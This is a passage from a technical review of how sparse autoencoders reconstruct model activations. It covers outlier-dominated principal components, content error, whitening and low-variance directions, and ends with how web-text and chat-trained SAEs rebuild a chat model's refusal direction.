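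The error outside PC1 matters for probes because they hardly use PC1. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the activations of eight models. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Average accuracy was 79–86% with the full activations but only 38–40% with PC1 alone, slightly above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. The information these probes use is therefore almost entirely in the part of the activation that the total FVU hardly measures.

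Content FVU reflects the error in that part better, but it is still weighted by variance, so, like total FVU, it can miss the loss of a low-variance probe direction.

The same thing happens in DINOv2, an image encoder that represents a picture as a grid of patches. At layer 8, PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance of the patch activations. SAEs with an average of 32 active latents had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343, about 26 times as high.

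Delisle and Tan also tested a version of DINOv2 with *registers*, extra tokens in which the model can store values that would otherwise appear as outliers on background patches. PC1 holds only 4% of the variance in this version, and the SAEs had a total FVU of 0.43 and a content FVU of 0.44. These SAEs look 33 times worse than the standard model's by total error, but are about 1.3 times worse by content error.

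### Public SAEs and the choice of tokens

Delisle and Tan's own SAEs are small, and they trained them on little text. They also ran about 50 public SAEs on WikiText to see whether larger ones have the same problem. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is only 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a collection for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, based on 12 SAEs for one model, Gemma 3 1B, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope on all tokens.

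When the ratio is near 1, the total error is close to the content error, but both can be large. Llama Scope's SAEs leave 32–44% of the content variance unexplained, and their published totals are nearly as high. Large public SAEs can therefore have content errors as large as those of Delisle and Tan's small SAEs.

Much of the difference between the collections comes from which tokens their developers left out. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text when they trained Gemma Scope, and Delisle and Tan did the same when they evaluated it. In a separate measurement on Gemma-2-2B, leaving out special tokens reduced PC1's share of the variance from 76.5% to 14.9%. The ratios also vary somewhat between layers, which the medians don't show. For example, Gemma Scope's ratio is 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B.

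The Qwen Team removed extremely long activations from *Qwen-Scope*'s training data to keep training stable. In the two models with the most outliers, many of these were from first tokens. *Qwen-Scope* gives no cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

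One of these SAEs, for layer 18, has a total FVU of 0.23 and a content FVU of 21 on all tokens. Without the tokens that have extreme activations, its total FVU rises to 0.33 and its content FVU falls to 0.34. Including these tokens therefore lowers the total FVU, even though the SAE reconstructs their content far worse than a constant would.

The approximation 1 ÷ (1 − w₁) gives a ratio of 345 for the two SAEs at layer 7, but the measured ratios are 175 and 220. The approximation is too high because these SAEs also reconstruct PC1 badly on a kind of activation left out of their training. Both have a total FVU slightly above 1, so over all tokens their reconstructions are slightly worse than using the average activation for every token.

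The filtered figures are the right ones for someone who reads latents or probe scores on ordinary tokens. Someone who splices reconstructions into the model at every position also has to deal with the long activations, for instance by leaving them unchanged.

Skipping the first token solves the problem in some models but not in others. It reduces PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the share only falls from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%. Researchers therefore have to measure PC1's share again after removing any tokens.

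Text length also changes the total FVU, because first tokens make up a larger share of a sample of short texts. For a public SAE trained on Pythia-160M, the total FVU rises from 2.4% on texts of 128 tokens to 11.9% on texts of 2,049 tokens, while the content FVU falls slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

### What normalizing each token changes

OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs have a low ratio for a different reason. Before passing an activation to the SAE or computing the error, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of the activation's entries from each entry and scale the result to length one, so no token can dominate the variance through size alone.

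Suppose 1% of tokens have activations 30 times as long as the others, all along one direction, and the other tokens have no component along it. In the original activations, this direction holds about 90% of the variance, so a perfect reconstruction of PC1 would make the content FVU 10 times the total FVU. After normalization, the direction holds about 1% of the variance, and the ratio is 1.01.

The real figures are similar. For one of OpenAI's SAEs, the ratio is 10.9 in GPT-2's original activation space and 1.03 in the normalized space. The ratio drops because long activations get less weight in the normalized measurement, so the drop is not evidence that the SAE preserves content better.

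Delisle and Tan also trained new SAEs on normalized activations to test whether this improves the reconstruction itself. They converted the outputs back to the original scale before comparing content errors. Compared with standard training, content FVU rose from 32% to 47% on Qwen-2.5-7B but barely changed on GPT-2 (13.7% to 13.8%) and Gemma-2-2B (19.8% to 19.5%).

The poor result for Qwen is not too surprising, because converting back to the original scale multiplies each token's error by the length of its activation. A small error on a normalized massive activation can therefore become very large. The error on the original scale is the relevant one here, because a fixed probe trained on original activations needs reconstructions on that same scale.

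Training without the long activations has a different drawback. On GPT-2, it lowered the content FVU on ordinary tokens slightly, from 13.6% to 13.4%, but raised it to 77 on all tokens. The model's loss with the reconstructions spliced in also rose, from 4.11 to 5.32. On Qwen, this training raised the content FVU even on ordinary tokens, from 28% to 34%.

### Bypassing PC1

Delisle and Tan's own remedy leaves every token in the data and takes PC1 out of the SAE's job. It has five steps:

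1. Compute the average training activation x̄ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Find PC1's direction v₁ from the covariance of these centered activations.
3. For each activation, compute the coefficient c = v₁·(x − x̄) and subtract cv₁.
4. Train an ordinary TopK SAE to reconstruct the remainder.
5. Add cv₁ and x̄ back to the SAE's output before it returns to the language model.

If r̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the remainder, the full reconstruction is

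x̂ = x̄ + cv₁ + r̂

The last step is necessary because the model depends on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced c with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the next-token loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. The bypass copies c from the original activation, so it preserves PC1 almost exactly but doesn't explain what PC1 does in the model.

The bypass reduced the content FVU in all nine models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content FVU fell by 33.9%, from 33.0% to 21.8% of the content variance, and the splice cost fell by 44%. In the other eight models, the content FVU fell by only 0.8–4.9% and the splice cost by only 0.6–10.6%, even though PC1 also holds more than 90% of the variance in five of them.

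The number of active latents aligned with PC1 helps explain the difference. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as aligned if the squared cosine between its decoder direction and v₁ was at least 0.01. On very long activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were aligned in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On ordinary tokens, the average was about 3 in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen. Qwen's SAEs therefore had far more capacity to gain from the bypass on ordinary text.

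Latents that are only partly aligned with PC1 can also cause errors in other directions. Suppose PC1 is the first of two coordinates, and two latents with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) reconstruct the activation (1000, 0). Each latent needs an activity of about 833, and their contributions to the second coordinate cancel. If one activity is 1% too high, the reconstruction is off by 5 along PC1 and by 6.7 along the second coordinate. The error of 5 is negligible next to 1000, but the error of 6.7 could be larger than all the ordinary variation along the second coordinate.

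This would fit the errors on Qwen's long activations, where the mean squared error outside PC1 was 21,004 for the standard SAEs and 2,506 with the bypass. These activations make up 1.9% of the tokens but account for two thirds of the total improvement. On Qwen's ordinary tokens, the squared error outside PC1 fell by 15%, less than half the headline figure of 33.9%. It fell by 1.9% in GPT-2 and by 0.8% in Pythia-1.4B.

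Many different combinations of partly aligned latents can reconstruct PC1, so SAEs trained from different random starting points use different combinations. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurts the model most have no match in a second SAE. In the models with this problem, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The comparison so far slightly favors the bypass, because it passes on 65 numbers per token (64 latent activities and c). To check how much the extra number contributes, Delisle and Tan trained bypass SAEs with 63 active latents. These kept 75% of the reduction in content error on GPT-2, 80% on Pythia-1.4B, 68% on Gemma-2-2B and 99.4% on Qwen. The extra number therefore explains a fifth to a third of the small gains on the first three models and almost none of the large gain on Qwen.

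In another control on DINOv2, bypassing a random direction instead of PC1 left the content FVU at 0.344. Bypassing PC1 lowered it to 0.333, so the small gain in DINOv2 comes from bypassing PC1 in particular.

### Lower content error and better concepts

If the bypass SAEs preserve more of the content, their latents might also match human concepts better. Delisle and Tan tested this with *sparse probing*, which trains a classifier on a small number of latents. Their four datasets were two of reviews labeled by sentiment, one of news articles labeled by topic, and one of short texts labeled by emotion. For each task, they averaged each latent's activity over up to 64 tokens, chose the 20 latents that carried the most information about the label, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

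The bypass changed average accuracy on the four tasks by less than one percentage point in each of the eight models tested, ranging from −0.31 points in GPT-2 to +0.95 in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen, where the content error had fallen by a third, accuracy rose by 0.38 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.89. In Pythia-1.4B, which had the largest gain in accuracy, the content error had fallen by only 1.6%.

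Accuracy had room to improve, since 20 latents gave about 79% in Qwen, while a probe on the full activation reached 86%. The result depends somewhat on how the latents are read. With only the last token's latents, accuracy rose by 2.2 points in Qwen and 5.9 in Pythia-160M, and changed by less than 0.6 in the other six models. But content error had fallen by only 1.4% in Pythia-160M, so these gains don't match the reductions in content error either.

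A second test supports the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe a latent from examples and another use the description to predict where the latent would be active. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For latents chosen at random, the bypass changed the average score by no more than about 0.03 in any model. For the latents whose removal did the most damage, the scores rose clearly in five models, but the bypass also changed which latents those were. Without it, most of them were latents that reconstruct PC1.

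So a lower content error is not good evidence that an SAE's latents match concepts better. Most of the variance the bypass recovers in Qwen comes from very long activations, which probably have little to do with the sentiment or topic of a text. Even on ordinary tokens, the recovered variance may lie along directions irrelevant to these four tasks, or it may be spread over too many latents to help a probe that uses only 20 of them.

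Very different content errors went with nearly equal results in Qwen, but similar reconstruction scores can also go with quite different results on concepts. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with SAEs that select latents by the angle between the activation and each latent's direction, ignoring the activation's length. The two kinds explain about the same share of the total variance, but their sparse-probing results differ by 14.6%, and the standard SAE fails on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations.

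Sparse probing also uses only a few latents, while a fixed probe uses the whole reconstruction. The small changes in accuracy therefore don't show whether the bypass reduces w·e, the error in a fixed probe's score.

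## Low-variance components and what whitening changes

Content FVU leaves out PC1 but still weights each remaining component by its variance, as does the squared error that SAEs minimise in training. Information theory describes which components a code with a limited budget should drop to keep the squared error low.

### Reverse water-filling

Rate–distortion theory studies the smallest average error that a code can achieve with a given number of bits. Suppose that the principal components of an activation are independent and normally distributed, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each bit spent on a component cuts its squared error to a quarter, so the next fraction of a bit saves most on the component with the largest remaining error. The best code keeps spending bits there until the largest errors level off at a common value γ. It spends nothing on a component whose variance is below γ.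 In symbols,

Dᵢ = min(γ, λᵢ)

Rᵢ = ½ log₂(λᵢ ÷ Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the mean squared error of component i and Rᵢ is the number of bits it gets. A larger budget lowers γ. Engineers call this rule *reverse water-filling*. Dividing Dᵢ by the variance gives the directional FVU:

FVU(vᵢ) = min(1, γ ÷ λᵢ)

*Regularized Residual Quantization* (2017), a paper on learning sparse dictionaries, notes that the code's output has variance λᵢ − γ for components whose variance λᵢ is above the threshold γ, and zero for the rest. Components just above the threshold are therefore kept but heavily shrunk.

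For three components with variances of 100, 4 and 0.25 and a budget of 4.32 bits, the threshold is γ = 1. The budget can include a fraction of a bit because a code can describe many activations together, which Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, point out is more efficient than describing each one separately.

| Variance | Bits | Squared error | Directional FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
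| 100 | 3.32 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Total: 104.25 | 4.32 | 2.25 | 2.2% |

The code deletes the third component, yet the total FVU is only 2.2%. One more bit would reduce the error by 0.19 if it were used for the third component, and by 1 if it were split between the other two. The third component gets no bits until the total FVU falls below 0.7%.

### Where the analogy breaks

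An SAE limits how many latents are active, but each active latent can take any positive value. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes SAE training as a rate–distortion problem, but uses the sum of the latents' magnitudes in place of bits. One latent can also reconstruct several components at once. If its decoder direction is (0.995, 0.1), it adds a little along the second component whenever it adds a lot along the first, without needing another active latent. This helps when the two components vary together on the tokens where the latent is active. Principal components are uncorrelated over all tokens, but they can still depend on one another in this way unless the data are Gaussian.

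A low-variance direction can also have a large component on a few tokens. Suppose a direction has a component of 30 on one token in 10,000 and zero on all others. Its variance is 0.09, less than that of the component deleted in the example. But on the rare token, a single latent would remove a squared error of 900, so a TopK SAE benefits from using one there. The SAE must dedicate a latent to this direction, but that latent takes up none of the 64 active places on other tokens.

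Small variation present on every token and spread over many directions is much harder for an SAE to reconstruct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case where an activation has one stable component plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over many perpendicular directions. With one latent per direction, a TopK SAE keeps only the largest components on each token. If it has 63 active latents left per token for 999 such directions, it recovers about a third of their variance.

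An autoencoder may also fail to exploit sparsity in its data. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) studied shallow autoencoders that compress sparse Gaussian data to one-bit codes. They proved that gradient descent does no better on this data than on Gaussian data without sparsity. For other distributions, they give evidence that the learned solution changes abruptly once the data are sparse enough. Their autoencoders have no sparse code, so the proof doesn't apply to SAEs, but it is a reason not to dismiss the Gaussian rule just because activations are not Gaussian.

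### Error by component rank

The direct test would be to plot an SAE's directional FVU against the rank of the principal component. Nobody seems to have published such a curve, although producing one would take little compute. If reverse water-filling described SAEs well, the curve would rise as γ ÷ λᵢ and flatten at 1.

The nearest published measurement only separates PC1 from all the other components, but Delisle and Tan's comparison with 64 fixed components also lets us put an upper limit on how much variance an SAE misses in the later ones. In GPT-2, keeping only the 64 components after PC1 left 54% of the content variance unexplained, so that share lies beyond the 65th component. An SAE with 64 active latents left 14% unexplained. It therefore misses at most 26% of the variance beyond the 65th component (14 ÷ 54), which would happen if all its error lay there. The same calculation gives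 upper limits of 34–40% for seven other models and 53% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

So these SAEs recover much of what a fixed set of 64 components would delete. But these limits are averages weighted by variance, so they mostly describe the components just beyond the 65th. An SAE could meet them while losing the lowest-ranked components completely.

The predictability of the error is weaker evidence. When an SAE deletes a component, the error is a linear function of the activation. In the three-component example, a linear map from x would explain 23% of the variance of the error. Engels and colleagues measured 15–72% in real SAEs, which is compatible with many components being deleted or shrunk but doesn't show that those components have low variance.

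### Whitening

*Whitening* rescales the principal components to equal variance before the SAE sees them. It subtracts the average activation, computes each component, and divides it by its standard deviation:

yᵢ = vᵢ·(x − x̄) ÷ √(λᵢ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by almost zero. Reversing the steps turns the SAE's output back into an ordinary activation.

If ε is negligible and training minimises the squared error of y, the average loss is the sum of the directional FVUs of all the components, so each component counts equally. In the three-component example, the same 4.32 bits would give every component a directional FVU of 13.6%. The reconstruction would no longer lose the third component, but the total FVU would rise from 2.2% to 13.6%.

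In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) tested whitening on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained TopK SAEs and SAEs with an L1 penalty, which they call ReLU SAEs. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. For each of two TopK budgets and three penalty strengths, they trained one SAE with whitening and one without, then compared the pairs on SAEBench.

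| Measure | L1 SAEs | L1, whitened | TopK SAEs | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Next-token loss recovered | 98.0% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 96.8% |

Sparse probing accuracy on 35 yes-or-no tasks, with each concept read from a single latent, rose by about 5.5 percentage points, or 7%. Reconstruction got worse. The variance explained fell by about 5%, which the paper calls modest, but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose by more than a fifth. The share of language-model loss not recovered more than doubled for L1 SAEs and more than tripled for TopK SAEs.

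Whitening also improved the L1 SAEs on two tests of whether deleting latents affects only the intended concept. One score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 and the other from 0.02 to 0.10. TopK SAEs showed no significant change on either test.

It is doubtful that these gains come from the low-variance components, because the training loss still weights components by variance. Saraswatula and Klindt convert the SAE's output back to the original scale before they compute the reconstruction error. Only the sparsity penalty applies to the whitened scale, and for an L1 SAE this can put low-variance components at a greater disadvantage than training without whitening. Suppose that two components have variances of 100 and 0.01, and that a separate latent reconstructs a typical value of each. Without whitening, the latents have activities of 10 and 0.1 and remove squared errors of 100 and 0.01, so the first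 removes 100 times as much error per unit of penalty. With whitening, both activities are 1, and the first removes 10,000 times as much error per unit of penalty.

The paper's explanation is that whitening makes training easier. In a simulation with two coordinates, the sparsest dictionary matched the true one only after whitening. That could explain why single latents match concepts better after whitening. Whether the reconstruction preserves low-variance directions remains open, because sparse probing does not evaluate the reconstruction.

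### Whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations from four models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut the content error by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% from bypassing PC1 with the same number of coefficients, but total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value. The results changed much less on the other three models.

| Model | Change in content error | Change in total error | Change in next-token loss |
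|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −39.4% | +142% | −0.040 |
| GPT-2 | −1.6% | +13% | +0.022 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −1.4% | +5% | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +1.2% | +12% | −0.001 |

In Qwen, the extra error is along PC1. The published totals imply that PC1 accounts for about three quarters of the whitened SAE's squared error and almost none of the standard SAE's. That error is still less than 0.1% of PC1's variance. When Delisle and Tan spliced the reconstructions into the model, it predicted better with the whitened SAE's than with the standard SAE's, even though the standard SAE has the lower total error.

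The constant ε also makes this experiment a poor test of equal weighting. Delisle and Tan set ε to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, all the other components together hold only 0.112% of the total variance, so at most 11 of the other 3,583 can have a variance above ε. For nearly all the rest, λᵢ + ε is close to ε, so whitening divides them by almost the same number. It greatly shrinks PC1 relative to the others but keeps most of the differences among the others. This probably explains why the result is so close to the bypass result.

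Whitening cut the content error by 18% on Qwen's ordinary tokens, which exclude the massive activations and are the part of the data that most researchers care about. But this result doesn't show whether whitening helped with the lowest-ranked components.

### Dead latents

When variance is extremely concentrated, whitening also reduces the number of *dead* latents, which almost never become active. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model whose residual stream has most of its variance in a few dozen components. Without normalization, more than 99% of the latents were dead, although the SAEs could explain over 60% of the variance. Whitening brought the share of dead latents below 30%. Rescaling each coordinate without finding principal components worked about as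 well, probably because the high-variance directions in this model mostly line up with single coordinates.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, reduced dead latents by almost the opposite method. They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention blocks, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These outputs vary in relatively few directions, and the researchers initialized the decoder directions inside this high-variance subspace. Together with a change of optimizer, this cut dead latents from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with a million latents. Having fewer dead latents is therefore not evidence that an SAE preserves low-variance components better.

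### The same problem in images

A well-known precedent in computer vision shows that low-variance components can be the useful ones. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) computed the principal components of the pixels in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. They then trained an image classifier on the photographs, keeping only some of these components. Test accuracy was 45% with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold 20%.

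The experiment shows that a reconstruction can keep most of the variance and still lose much of what a classifier needs. It doesn't show that one low-variance component is more useful for classification than one high-variance component. The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to 110%, and the bottom set almost certainly contains many more dimensions, because the variance of natural images falls off steeply. The result also depends on the images. In datasets without backgrounds, the top components were about as useful for classification as for reconstruction.

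In a second experiment, closer to the situation of an SAE, Balestriero and LeCun trained autoencoders on photographs from ten classes. Some were trained only to reconstruct the image, and others also to make the class readable from the code. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

They also found that autoencoders learn the top components first and the bottom ones much later. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives a similar rule for diffusion models. The time a component takes to reach its correct variance grows as a power of 1 ÷ λᵢ. Experiments with fully connected networks confirmed the rule, but convolutional networks learned in a different order. If SAEs behave similarly, a short training run could lose low-variance components that the sparsity budget has room for.

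Later work on language models also looks at weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) removed groups of singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along different directions) from transformer weights. Removing the largest always did the most damage, but in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. This is at best indirect evidence about low-variance directions, because activations can still vary a lot along a direction that a weight matrix barely stretches.

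### Signal or noise

Many low-variance components may be noise, and if so, whitening wastes latents on them by giving every component equal weight. Saraswatula and Klindt raise this as a possible reason for their lower reconstruction scores. In the three-component example, if the third component had no useful content, whitening would increase the error on the other two without any benefit.

Apart from rounding errors, the text completely determines a trained model's activation, so even the smallest component depends on something in the input. The objection that such a component is noise must therefore mean that the model doesn't use it and that researchers can learn nothing of interest from it. These are separate claims and need different tests.

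Removing low-variance components and measuring the next-token loss can show whether the model uses them. Wang and colleagues ran this test in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding components back from highest variance to lowest. Recovering 99% of the loss caused by deleting the activation took 96.9% of the dimensions in the residual stream, but only 39.1% in the attention block's output. The model therefore can't do without most of the residual stream's lower-ranked components as a group, though it can nearly do without the lowest 60% of the attention output's components.

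This doesn't establish how much each component matters relative to its size. With outlier activations excluded, every component in the residual stream had a standard deviation above 1% of the largest. Removing thousands of them changes the activation substantially, and the size of that change alone might explain the damage. A better test would remove an equal amount of variance from different parts of the ranking. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a similar control for the unembedding by comparing changes of equal length.

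Reproducibility is another useful check, because two SAEs trained from different starting points should not learn the same directions if those directions are fitted to noise. Delisle and Tan removed leading components from Pythia-160M's activations and trained two SAEs on what remained. With only PC1 removed, 86% of the 50 most important latents in one SAE had a close match in the other. With the top 50 components removed, the figure was still 84%. Some structure below the 50th component is therefore stable, although the most important latents may come from the highest-variance components that remained, and two SAEs are a small sample.

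Researchers can check their own concepts by testing whether a probe limited to low-ranked components predicts the labels on new text. The components should come from a separate, large sample, because small variances are hard to estimate. Saraswatula and Klindt fitted their whitening for Gemma-2-2B on 32,768 activations of 2,304 dimensions, or about 14 activations per dimension, so some of their smallest components may partly reflect the particular sample. Running this probe and the removal test on successive bands of components would show how far down the ranking whitening is worthwhile, and ε could then be set to suppress the components below that point.

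## The refusal direction rebuilt by SAEs trained on web text and on chat

A direction's share of the variance in activations depends on the text that produced them. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in web text than in a chatbot's logs, so representing what sets them apart would do little to reduce the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on web text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on web text and one on conversations, then compared how well each rebuilt the direction along which a small chat model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Their interim report covered a single model, but later work has studied the same direction in a larger one.

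### The refusal direction

A chat model starts as a *base model*, trained only to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. To find the *refusal direction*, a researcher gives the chat model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, saves the activation at the last token of each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

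r = (mean x on harmful instructions) − (mean x on harmless instructions)

The refusal direction is a difference-of-means direction. The last token of each prompt usually belongs to the fixed template that opens the model's turn, so it is the same in every prompt. Any difference between the mean activations at that token must then come from the instructions before it.

The refusal direction r affects the model's behavior, while it is unclear whether the model uses many other probe directions. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding r to the activations makes chat models refuse even harmless requests. But r may not be the only refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so an SAE could preserve one and lose another.

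### Comparing the averages before and after reconstruction

Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the residual stream at layer 13 of 24 in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained with an L1 penalty on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text and other documents, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They wrapped each Pile document in the chat template, as if a user had sent it, so the training data for both SAEs included the template's special tokens.

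They then passed the activations from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions through each SAE and computed the same difference from the reconstructions:

r̂ = (mean x̂ on harmful instructions) − (mean x̂ on harmless instructions)

The SAE's offset b cancels, so r̂ is a sum of decoder directions, each weighted by the difference in its latent's average activation between the two sets. Kissane and colleagues compared r̂ with r using their cosine similarity and the relative squared error, ‖r − r̂‖² ÷ ‖r‖².

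Subtracting one formula from the other gives

r − r̂ = (mean e on harmful instructions) − (mean e on harmless instructions)

The test therefore detects errors that differ systematically between harmful and harmless prompts, as when an SAE halves the gap between the two classes. A shift that affects both classes equally cancels out, although it could move many prompts across a fixed probe's threshold.

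Noise that varies from prompt to prompt mostly averages out. With 64 prompts per class, its variance in the difference between the class averages is 1/32 of its variance on a single prompt. In the earlier worked example, noise of variance 0.25 cut a probe's accuracy from 84% to 76%. The same noise would typically change the measured difference by about 9%. Using more prompts would shrink this change further but would not reduce the probe's mistakes.

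Unlike the cosine, the relative error depends on the length of r̂. If r̂ points in the same direction as r but is half as long, the cosine is 1 and the relative error is 0.25. Both scores get worse if the SAE creates a false difference in another direction. Suppose r is (1, 0) and r̂ is (1, 1). The cosine is then 0.71 and the relative error is 1, the same error as if the SAE had deleted r, even though a fixed probe along r would still measure the full gap.

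The relevant number for such a probe is g = r·r̂ ÷ ‖r‖², the share of the gap between the class averages that survives reconstruction. If the two classes are equally common and the gap accounts for a share B of the variance along r, the directional FVU along r is at least (1 − g)²B. In the worked example B is one half, so an SAE that halved the gap would have a directional FVU of at least 0.125. Kissane and colleagues did not report g.

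An SAE could rebuild the refusal direction r well and still delete a low-variance component that a logistic-regression probe for harmfulness uses. The same could happen with any direction computed as a difference of means.

### Total scores and the refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues first computed the usual scores on 20 texts of 2,048 tokens from each dataset.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Splice cost |
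|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on. On chat data, the Pile SAE has a total FVU of 24.6%, compared with 18.8% for the chat SAE. The Pile SAE recovers 95.1% of the loss and the chat SAE 96.2%, where 0% is the result of deleting the activation. Based on these numbers alone, many researchers would accept the Pile SAE for work on a chat model.

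The two SAEs differed more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction r. The chat SAE's reconstruction r̂ had a clearly higher cosine with r and a lower relative error than the web-text SAE's, although the chat SAE uses fewer latents per token on chat data.

A second test measured how many latents it takes to describe r. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted new weights to the top k latents so that the weighted sum of their decoder directions came as close to r as possible. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to get closer to r than the chat SAE got with one. A six-percentage-point difference in variance explained thus went with a more than thirtyfold difference in the number of latents. Because this test refits the weights, it measures whether suitable decoder directions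 exist, not whether the encoder gives the latents the right activity.

The top latents also differed in what they seemed to represent. In the chat SAE, the two with the largest positive differences were active on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, and the third, with a negative difference, at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile SAE, the top latent was often active at the end of a chatbot's answer, and the second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers describe these readings as shallow, but if they are roughly right, someone looking at the Pile SAE's top latents would not have guessed that they were related to refusal.

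### Training data and model weights

Another possible explanation for the Pile SAE's poor performance is that only fine-tuning creates refusal and web text can't bring it out. To compare the effects of the data and the model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the Qwen 1.5 0.5B base model, with the same tokens, template and settings. They tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

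The SAE trained on the base model with chat data rebuilt the refusal direction r better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. One of its latents was also closer to r than any latent in the other SAE. For this direction, the choice of training text mattered more than whether the SAE was trained on the base model or the chat model.

This fits with what the same four researchers reported earlier in 2024, in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They found that splicing a base model's SAE into the chat version of Mistral-7B gave nearly the same next-token loss as the chat model's own SAE, once they excluded the fewer than 1% of activations with extreme lengths. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also concludes that transfer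 depends on the model and the fine-tuning. But the Mistral SAEs were all trained on the Pile, so comparing them could not reveal information that they all failed to preserve.

The evidence on the refusal direction comes from only one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and data. All the SAEs had an L1 penalty, and the researchers were unsure whether TopK SAEs would behave the same way. Chance in training could also have affected the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting points shared just 30% of their latents, although SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

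Still, three SAEs trained on chat data all rebuilt the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE did. One of them was trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, a quarter as many as the Pile SAE. The Pile SAE may have been unusually bad by chance, but that is not the most likely explanation.

### Concept frequency

Kissane and colleagues think the Pile SAE lacks a good refusal latent because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile. Text that mentions harm is more common there. The Pile SAE's latent closest to the refusal direction r was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, whereas the chat SAE's best latent marked the end of a harmful request.

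They based this explanation partly on a much larger study at Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had their own latent. Common concepts nearly always did and rare ones mostly didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million live latents, that is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

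If the same rule held for a small SAE with 32,768 latents, a concept would have to account for about one token in 33,000 before the SAE represented it separately. This is a rough estimate, because it extrapolates a long way and the rule comes from the names of things, while a harmful request can take any form.

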